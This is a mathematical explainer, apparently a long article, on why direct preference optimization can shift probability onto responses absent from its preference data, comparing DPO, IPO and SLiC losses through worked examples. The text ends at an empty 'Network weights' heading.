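# Why direct preference optimization can put probability on poor responses outside its data

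## What does direct preference optimization train, and what lies outside its data?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments that one answer is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the second model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities, so that the better answer in each judged pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The training loss contains only the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't directly fix the probability of answers nobody compared. A trained model can end up giving some of those answers, including bad ones, a large share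 of the probability.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model, which researchers in this field call a "policy", assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The network outputs an unnormalized score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others.

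### Learning a reward from pairs

RLHF and DPO start from the same data. For a prompt $x$ there are two responses, and an annotator marks one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that people pick the better response more reliably as the difference in reward grows:

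$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the annotator's choice. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these predictions.

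Next comes the policy. The standard goal is a high reward without too much drift from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

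The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text used to train the reward model. The average in the formula runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty covers any response that becomes likely under the policy, whether or not an annotator ever compared it.

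### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this maximization has an exact solution, and that the solution can be read backwards. Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Those values do not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$, the normalizer, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

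$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

We now minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. If two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal odds in its favor are $e$ to 1 at $\beta = 1$, or 73% against 27%, and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

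Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

This looks useless at first, because $Z$ is a sum over every response the model could write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same in both and cancels. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a response's implicit reward, written $\hat{r}$ below, and the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the margin, $m$. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to that margin and averaged over the pairs:

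$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)$$

Training increases the margin, more strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on this margin, so the preferred response's own probability may rise or fall during training.

The cancellation saves computation, but it also removes the one term that summed over all responses. Only the requirement that probabilities add up to one then constrains a response that was never compared. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the winner's probability doubles and the loser's halves. The margin goes from 0 to 0.14. It also reaches 0.14 if the winner falls to a tenth of its old probability and the loser to a fortieth. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the pair's probability has moved to other responses.

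Rafailov and colleagues assume a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability, and they link the optimal policy to a reward function that fits the preference pairs. When there are few pairs, many reward functions may fit them, so the derivation does not show that DPO recovers people's true preferences from every dataset.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC

The cancellation does not depend on the logistic function. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed that learning from pairs is a form of binary classification, and that many classification losses can replace $-\log\sigma$. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) named the resulting methods direct alignment algorithms and wrote each method's loss as the average of $g(m)$ over the data, where $m$ is the margin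 and $g$ is a convex function.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if the line stays above the graph between its two ends. For example, $x^2$ is strictly convex and has a single lowest point. The hinge $\max(0, 1-x)$ is convex but not strictly convex, because it is flat from $x = 1$ onward, and every point on the flat part is a minimum. The function $x^4 - x^2$ is not convex, because it has two valleys with a hump between them. With two variables, $(a-b)^2$ is convex but not strictly convex, because raising $a$ and $b$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Preference losses also depend on a difference, so many policies can have the same lowest loss even when $g$ is strictly convex.

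Three choices of $g$ account for most of the research:

| Method | $g(m)$ | Loss at $m=0$ | At $m=1$ | At $m=3$ | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | no finite margin |
| IPO (squared) | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | $m = 1$ exactly |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | every $m \geq 1$ |

IPO stands for identity preference optimization and SLiC for sequence likelihood calibration. The last column matters most. If the annotators' choices never conflict, DPO's logistic loss always rewards a wider margin, so training has no natural stopping point. IPO's inventors saw this as a flaw, because the policy can move far from the reference policy however large $\beta$ is, and they replaced the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023)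 points out that IPO keeps the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's close to the reference policy's ratio, but does not keep either probability close to its reference value.

The formulas vary between papers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives IPO in its original scaling, where the difference between the two log-ratios has a target of $1/(2\tau)$. That is the squared loss in the table with $\beta = 2\tau$, up to a constant factor. For SLiC the difference is more than notation. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used this loss:

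$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{demo}} \mid x)$$

The original SLiC loss has no reference policy in its hinge, and it has an extra term that rewards the model for giving high probability to a target response $y_{\text{demo}}$, such as a human-written one. Tang and colleagues set that term aside, and the general form with $g$ does not include it. Results for "SLiC" in the general form therefore apply only to the hinge.

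### Three supports

The support of a dataset is the set of responses it contains, and the support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. DPO involves three supports that are easy to confuse.

The preference pairs contain the responses that annotators compared. The fine-tuning demonstrations contain the responses that developers trained the model to imitate before preference training. The reference policy is the model produced by that fine-tuning. Its support, the set of responses with nonzero probability, includes every possible string of tokens because softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice what matters is how likely the reference policy makes a response. An out-of-distribution (OOD) response is one that appears in no preference pair for its prompt, though the reference policy may still produce it often.

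A widely used dataset shows how demonstrations, the responses in preference pairs and the reference policy's own output can differ. Stiennon and colleagues took 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its own author (a "TL;DR"), and hired people to compare alternative summaries. The posters' summaries served as demonstrations, while the pairs included summaries from several models as well as from the posters. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that demonstrations are at most 53 tokens long, while responses in the pairs run up to 169. In the DPO paper's own experiment on this data, the compared summaries came from a different fine-tuned model than the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the risk that text in borrowed pairs may look quite unlike what one's own model writes.

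For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable fine-tuned model, so they made one by training on the winning responses, which therefore also served as the demonstrations. The resulting reference policy can still generate many responses outside this set.

One of the posts that Stiennon and colleagues print is from a man who wants tips for a first date at the beach. A competent model could summarize it in a vast number of ways, some good and some with the facts wrong. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) lists 107,866 summaries and 64,832 rated pairs for 21,111 posts, an average of about five summaries and three comparisons per post. Every summary of the beach post that annotators did not compare is OOD, including many that the reference policy is reasonably likely to produce.

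The preference data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, sequences of 20 tokens, and the median winning summary is longer, at 32 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons, while the training split that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858. Even the larger set contains at most about 186,000 responses, spread over all the posts.

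Almost all of those $10^{94}$ sequences are gibberish that annotators arguably don't need to rule out, but the data also leaves out almost all sensible summaries. If only three tokens were sensible at each of 20 positions, one post would still have about 3.5 billion sensible summaries, and the data contains five. The DPO loss has no term that separates gibberish from sense, so whatever keeps probability away from gibberish has to come from the model's starting point and from the way a neural network generalizes.

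### What reward exploitation can mean without a reward model

In RLHF, a policy is trained to score well on a learned reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. "Reward exploitation" means that the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Rafailov and colleagues set out the two usual explanations in their 2024 paper.

A reward model may give high marks to poor responses for two reasons. The first is that the policy keeps producing new text during training, and the reward model may misjudge text unlike anything in the preference pairs. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing such text, but experiments have found it insufficient by itself. The second is misspecification: the reward model has learned the wrong lesson from the preference data, for instance that longer answers are better. More varied responses in the data would help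 with the first problem, but may not help with the second if annotators do favor length. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses "misspecification" more broadly, to include wrong scores on unseen responses, and names the narrow coverage of the preference data as its root cause.

Standard DPO uses no separate reward model and samples no new text from the policy during training. Its only reward is the implicit one, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is a function of the policy itself. A response has a positive implicit reward exactly when the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. DPO therefore has no second stage in which the policy could learn to exploit errors in a reward learned earlier, which is why Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for direct alignment algorithms.

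A response can have a high implicit reward and still have a negligible probability. If training raises a response's probability from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-10}$, its implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ is 4.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would be preferred about 99% of the time to a response whose probability did not change, yet the model will almost never produce it. The harm begins when a poor response outside the comparison data gains a substantial share of the probability.

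The DPO paper left open how overoptimization would appear in DPO. The 2024 paper addresses this question by measuring quality separately from the training objective. It uses GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beats the one in the dataset, and tracks this win rate as the policy moves away from the reference. Overoptimization then means that true quality falls while the loss keeps improving or the KL divergence keeps growing, and the term applies whether or not there is a separate reward model.

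## Why does the loss leave unseen responses undetermined?

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Four annotators compare responses 1 and 2, and three prefer response 1. Nobody compares response 3, so it is the OOD response. The policy in training is tabular, meaning that it has one logit for each response and can change each logit independently.

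All four labels concern the same margin $m$, so the average DPO loss is

$$L(m) = \tfrac{3}{4}\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1+e^{m}), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards match the annotators' three-to-one split, so $\sigma(m) = 3/4$ and $m = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. The reference policy makes responses 1 and 2 equally likely, so $m = 0.1 \log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$, and the best ratio of $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ to 1. The ratio is so extreme because dividing the annotators' log odds by a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power.

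That leaves two equations for three unknown probabilities: $\pi_1 = 59{,}049\,\pi_2$, and the three must sum to one. Response 3 can therefore have any probability between 0 and 1:

| $\pi_3$ | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | Average loss | Reward of response 3 for which this policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.000017 | 0.562 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.000014 | 0.562 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0000085 | 0.562 | 1.17 |
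| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.00000017 | 0.562 | 1.63 |

The last column comes from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, with rewards of 1.10 for response 1 and 0 for response 2. Each row is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for some reward function. These reward functions differ only on response 3, which does not appear in the data. Increasing that unknown reward by 0.92 raises the probability of response 3 from 1% to 99%.

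If response 3 is a poor answer, the first row describes a good model and the last row a bad one. The share of labels that the implicit rewards predict correctly does not distinguish them, because all four policies rank response 1 above response 2 and so match three labels out of four. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that such accuracy does not show that a model generates better responses. In the last row, for example, the probability of response 1 has fallen from 0.4 to 0.01.

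### The loss as a logistic regression

The algebra behind the example comes from work on robot control. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies on comparisons between short segments of behavior. They showed that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action taken from the same starting state. Rafailov and colleagues applied the argument to direct alignment algorithms in their 2024 paper on overoptimization.

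List every combination of a prompt and a response in some fixed order, and let $h$ be the vector of values $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in that order. For each preference pair, write a row $q$ with $+1$ in the winner's position, $-1$ in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. The product $q \cdot h$ is then the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and $\beta\, q \cdot h$ is the margin. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$, and for $n$ pairs the loss becomes

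$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\beta\,(Qh)_i\big)$$

With DPO's $g$ this is a logistic regression in which $Q$ holds the data and $h$ the coefficients. The connection is older than DPO: Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat the Bradley-Terry model itself as a special case of logistic regression. For the four labels in the example,

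$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variable in the third column is zero for every observation, so fitting cannot estimate its coefficient.

The null space of $Q$ is the set of vectors $u$ with $Qu = 0$. Adding such a vector to $h$ leaves every margin and therefore the loss unchanged, so $u$ is a flat direction. In these coordinates the loss is convex but not strictly convex. In the example, the null space consists of all vectors of the form $(a, a, b)$ and has two dimensions, with $b$ affecting response 3's probability. If only $a$ or only $b$ changed, the probabilities would no longer sum to one, so a valid policy has to balance the two. This leaves one dimension of freedom, and the table above shows policies along it.

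Real datasets leave far more freedom, because each comparison removes at most one dimension from the null space. A Reddit post may have billions of sensible summaries, and its few comparisons fix only a few of the ratios among them.

This holds for any choice of $g$, because every direct alignment loss depends on the policy only through $Qh$. On the same four labels, the SLiC hinge is lowest at a margin of 1, or a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, and IPO's squared loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5, or 148 to 1. The three methods differ greatly in how strongly they favor response 1 over response 2, but none of them determines the probability of response 3.

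### From flat directions to a proposition

Hejna and colleagues use the null space to construct new minima. They start from a policy $\hat\pi$ that minimizes the loss, choose a vector $u$ in the null space that is nonzero for at least one response in the data, and multiply each probability by $e^{u}$. The margins stay the same, but the probabilities may no longer sum to one. They restore the sum by adjusting the probability of a response outside the data, and call the resulting change in its log-probability $v$. That response's column in $Q$ is all zeros, so $v$ is also in the null space, and the new policy $\hat\pi e^{u+v}$ has the same loss as $\hat\pi$.

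For example, response 3 has probability 0.2 in the second row of the table. Dividing the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 by 80 reduces their sum from 0.8 to 0.01. Since all three probabilities must sum to 1, the probability of response 3 rises to 0.99, as shown in the last row.

Rafailov and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 1. It has two conditions:

1. Some nonzero vector in the null space of $Q$ involves only responses that appear in the data. In their notation, the null space has a non-trivial intersection with the span of $S$, the set of all winning and losing prompt-response combinations.
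2. Every prompt has at least one response that does not appear in the data.

If both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on out-of-distribution responses. The proof uses the method above and requires a $u$ with at least one negative component, so that at least one response in the data loses probability.

That requirement on $u$ is slightly too weak. If other components of $u$ are large and positive, the probabilities of the compared responses alone can sum to more than one, and no choice of $v$ can correct this. Choosing a $u$ whose nonzero components are all negative avoids the problem. The conclusion, however, could be stronger. A softmax policy always puts some probability on OOD responses, as does the reference policy before any preference training. The construction shows that an OOD response can take any share of the probability, up to almost all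 of it, without increasing the loss.

### Is the null-space condition hard to meet?

Rafailov and colleagues think some response will almost always be unseen, which is surely right for text. They call the null-space condition "harder" and satisfy it with conflicting preferences, where one label favors response 1 and another favors response 2.

But the condition does not require conflict. We can choose a prompt and set $u$ to $-c$ at every response to it that appears in the data, and to 0 everywhere else. Each row of $Q$ for that prompt has one $+1$ and one $-1$, both at responses where $u$ is $-c$, so its product with $u$ is $-c + c = 0$. Rows for other prompts have zeros in all these positions. Hence $Qu = 0$, and $u$ is nonzero only at responses in the data. This means that dividing the probability of every compared response to the prompt by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.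 The condition therefore holds for every DPO dataset, even one with a single label, because DPO defines a pair as two responses to the same prompt.

The same shift also works for robot segments if both segments in each comparison have the same length. Later actions have smaller weights, but the two segments have the same weights with opposite signs, so the shift cancels.

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) start from the same observation for a single pair, also without assuming conflicting labels. They call it "likelihood underdetermination".

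### What conflicting labels do

Conflicting labels matter for a different step of the proof. The proof starts with a policy that minimizes the loss, but for DPO such a policy may not exist.

The example in Rafailov and colleagues' paper has three responses and two labels, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and one preferring the reverse. Because the labels are equal and opposite, the average loss is lowest when the margin is 0, where it equals $\log 2$, or 0.693. Rafailov and colleagues give two policies that reach this minimum, $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and note that infinitely many others do too. These are the policies that give responses 1 and 2 equal weight. This assumes that the reference policy also gives the two equal weight. Otherwise, the best policies keep the reference's ratio between them.

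The policy $(0, 0, 1)$ is a solution only as a limit, and only along suitable paths, because its margin contains $\log 0 - \log 0$, which is undefined. Along the policies $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$, the loss is 0.693 for every positive $\varepsilon$. Along $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon^2, 1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)$, the margin is $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the loss grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This hardly affects the argument, because a policy with 99.9999% of its probability on response 3 and the rest split evenly is an exact minimum. Hejna and colleagues used $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ in the earlier version of the example, which makes the same point and avoids the undefined margin.

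If the conflicting label is removed and only the label for response 1 remains, the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ decreases toward zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so the loss has no minimum. Hejna and colleagues give $(1, 0, 0)$ as the solution in this case and note that it implies infinite rewards. But $(0.01, 0, 0.99)$ implies the same infinite margin between responses 1 and 2, so an infinite margin, like a finite one, leaves the probability of response 3 undetermined.

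Ford's 1957 condition for finite player scores in a tournament is that, however the players are divided into two nonempty groups, some player in the second group has beaten some player in the first. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the simplest violation, in which a player who has won at least once and never lost gets an infinite score. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change any predicted result, so a unique solution also needs a constraint that fixes the scale, such as requiring the scores to sum to one. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that, with such a constraint, Ford's condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate.

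Responses 1 and 2 in the running example meet Ford's condition, since each has beaten the other at least once. If they were the only responses, the constraint would fix their scores at 0.75 and 0.25. Response 3 is like a player who entered the tournament but never played a match. With response 3 in a group of its own, no result connects the two groups, so the condition fails. DPO's probabilities must sum to one, but this doesn't fix the scale, because the sum includes responses that were never compared, and a change in their share can offset a change in the share of the others.

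### Where the penalty on drift went

All this may seem odd for a method derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which covers every response the policy is likely to produce. Guo and colleagues locate the missing protection by splitting the DPO loss in two. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels on a pair favor its first response, and let $m$ be that response's implicit reward minus the other's. The average loss on the pair is

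$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m) \;=\; -\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)m \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\sigma(m)\right) \;+\; \log 2$$

Only the term with $p$ depends on the annotators' labels, and it favors a larger margin for the response that most of them chose. The KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m)$. It is zero when $m = 0$ and positive otherwise, so it pulls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities back toward the ratio in the reference policy.

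Standard DPO computes this pull only on the labeled pairs, so policies other than the reference can also bring it to zero. In the running example, where the only pair is responses 1 and 2, the KL term is zero at the reference policy $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and also at $(0.005, 0.005, 0.99)$. If the term also included the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3), it would be zero only at the reference policy. In general, a pull that acted on every pair of possible responses would anchor the whole distribution to the reference.

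Those extra pairs would need no annotator, because the term doesn't use labels. So the gap comes partly from the scarcity of human judgments and partly from the choice of which responses to compute the term over. Computing it over all responses is impossible in practice, and Guo and colleagues' method approximates it.

### Pairs that never conflict

Preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair, so many pairs have no opposing labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this situation, assuming that the policy is tabular and that the pairs are disjoint, so no response appears in more than one pair.

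Their Proposition 1 concerns how far each winner's probability rises relative to its loser's, measured from the reference policy. For every pair and every $\beta > 0$, at any global minimizer of the DPO loss,

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \to \infty$$

Disjoint pairs share no responses, so their margins can grow independently and each term $-\log\sigma(m_i)$ can be minimized separately. Each term approaches zero only as its margin $m_i$ goes to infinity.

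Corollary 1 gives this result in terms of probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A winner's probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can become infinite only if the loser's probability goes to zero. A policy is then a global minimizer exactly when every loser has zero probability and every winner has positive probability. The probability can be divided between winners and responses outside the data in any way that leaves each winner some.

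"Global minimizer" again refers to a limit, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. To approach that limit, each winner's probability must stay above some fixed positive value, or at least shrink far more slowly than its loser's. Along the policies $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$, the winner's and loser's probabilities vanish equally fast, so the loss on a single label stays at 0.693.

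That share can be tiny. In the running example, with a single label preferring response 1 to response 2, suppose a policy gives response 1 a probability of 0.99 and makes response 2 $10^{54}$ times less likely than response 1. Its margin is 12.4 and its loss is about 0.000004. Another policy with the same ratio between the two responses has the same loss, even if it gives response 1 a probability of one in a million and puts nearly all the probability on response 3. Fisch and colleagues point out that a DPO policy can fit its preference data perfectly and almost never produce the good responses in them. This differs from ordinary overfitting, which makes a model repeat its training examples too readily.

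They remark that one could infer the same conclusions from Rafailov and colleagues' proposition, whose assumptions differ slightly. This is correct for the free movement of probability, since the uniform shift of all compared responses doesn't require conflicting labels. The infinite margins still require the separate argument, because Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes that some policy attains the minimum.

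The pairs don't have to be disjoint for the margins to grow to infinity. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 and response 2 to response 3. The pairs share response 2, but both margins can still grow forever if $\pi_1$ becomes vastly larger than $\pi_2$, and $\pi_2$ vastly larger than $\pi_3$. The corollary does change, because the probability of response 2 must go to zero even though it won a comparison. Only a cycle of preferences can stop the margins from growing together. The shortest cycle is a single pair with opposing labels, and a longer one arises here if annotators also prefer response 3 to response 1.

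A language model isn't tabular. Its responses share parameters, so changing the probability of one usually changes the probability of others. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is still closer to practice than it looks, because policies have billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons to fit. A network therefore plausibly has the capacity to satisfy every label, but where it puts the remaining probability depends on how training moves through the many policies with equally low loss.

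### What β changes

Raising $\beta$ strengthens the KL penalty in RLHF, but Fisch and colleagues argue that in DPO on disjoint pairs, it can only slow the approach to a degenerate solution and "cannot alter the final destination."

Let $d$ be the log of the ratio in their Proposition 1, so that the margin is $\beta d$. For any positive $\beta$, the loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta d})$ keeps falling as $d$ grows. A larger $\beta$ only means that the policy reaches a given loss with a smaller change. A loss of 0.0067 requires a margin of 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 148 at $\beta = 1$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

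For a tabular policy with a single pair, one can calculate the speed exactly. Gradient descent in very small steps increases $d$ at the rate $2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. The table gives the resulting ratio between the winner and the loser when the reference policy makes them equally likely:

| Amount of training (learning rate × steps) | Ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ | Ratio at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
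| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | about 2,750 | about 196 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{43}$ | about 2 million |

At the start of training, a larger $\beta$ changes the ratio faster, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. The gradient then fades much sooner at $\beta = 1$, so the ratio grows far more slowly than it does with a smaller $\beta$, though it still has no upper limit. A developer who stops early can therefore benefit from a large $\beta$, even though $\beta$ changes neither the infimum of the loss nor the set of limiting policies.

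In DPO, $\beta$ changes the optimal ratio between compared responses only when labels conflict. With three labels against one, that ratio is $3^{1/\beta}$ to 1, so raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers it from 59,049 to 3. IPO's target ratio depends on $\beta$ even without conflict. But at $\beta = 1$, the policies $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$ and $(0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99)$ have the same DPO loss on the four labels, although they give very different probabilities to the third response, which annotators never compared.

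## Is the objective non-convex, and would full coverage give one good solution?

Whether the DPO loss is convex depends on how the policy is parameterized. Convex and non-convex functions can each have one minimum or many, though people sometimes call the loss "non-convex" to mean that many policies share its lowest value. Rafailov and colleagues claim only that the loss is not strictly convex.

| Numbers that describe the policy | Is the loss convex in them? | Do the valid values form a convex set? |
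|---|---|---|
| One free logit per response | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | Yes | No, a curved surface |
| Probabilities | No | Yes |
| Network weights | No, in general | Yes |

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex problem needs both a convex loss and a convex set of allowed values, and only the first row has both.

### Logits and log-probabilities

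If $z_i$ is the logit of response $i$, then $\log \pi_i$ is $z_i$ minus the log of the softmax denominator. Both responses in a pair share that denominator, so it cancels, and the margin is $\beta(z_w - z_l)$ plus a constant set by the reference policy. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, so every direct alignment loss with a convex $g$ is convex in the logits.

The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, shows where the loss curves. In the running example, where three of four labels prefer response 1 to response 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the Hessian at the best margin is

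$$H = \beta^2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The loss curves upward when the logits of responses 1 and 2 move apart. It stays constant when only the logit of response 3 changes or when all three logits rise by the same amount.

Hejna and colleagues use the same matrix in their appendix. They note that strict convexity requires it to have full rank, which they call unlikely because possible responses far outnumber comparisons. For DPO, full rank is impossible because adding a constant to all the logits never changes a margin. That flat direction is harmless because it doesn't change the policy either, so only other flat directions matter.

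The loss is still convex in the log-probabilities, but the probabilities must sum to one. Requiring a convex function to equal a fixed value usually doesn't define a convex set, although requiring it to be at most that value does. Hejna and colleagues call the constraint "also convex" because the exponential function is convex, but that doesn't follow.

We can check this with two of the equally good policies from the running example, those with $\pi_3 = 0.01$ and $\pi_3 = 0.99$. The midpoint of their log-probabilities gives responses 1 and 3 a "probability" of 0.0995 each and response 2 almost none. These add up to about 0.2 instead of 1, so the midpoint is not a policy.

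The slip matters little. Multiplying the midpoint by 5 makes it a valid policy with $\pi_3 = 0.5$. This only adds a constant to the log-probabilities, so the loss stays the same. Any policy corresponds to a set of logits that is unique up to a constant, and the problem is convex in the logits. For a tabular policy, the loss therefore has no local minimum worse than the global one.

### Probabilities

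For a single label and a reference policy that makes the two responses equally likely, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $a$ is the winner's probability and $b$ the loser's. Hold $a$ fixed. When $\beta$ is at most 1, $b^\beta$ is concave in $b$, meaning that its graph bends downward, and taking $\log(1 + \cdot)$ of a concave function keeps it concave. The loss is therefore non-convex in the probabilities.

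For example, take $\beta = 0.1$ and $a = 0.4$, and move any probability removed from the loser to response 3. The loss is 0.693 at $b = 0.4$ and 0.362 at $b = 0.0001$. At the midpoint, a convex function would be no higher than the average of these two values, 0.528, but the loss is 0.659.

A $\beta$ above 1 makes the loss convex only for small $b$. The loss is still concave wherever $(b/a)^\beta$ exceeds $\beta - 1$.

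None of this creates bad local minima. Switching from logits to probabilities can change whether the loss is convex, but it doesn't change which policies have a lower loss than all their neighbors.

### Network weights

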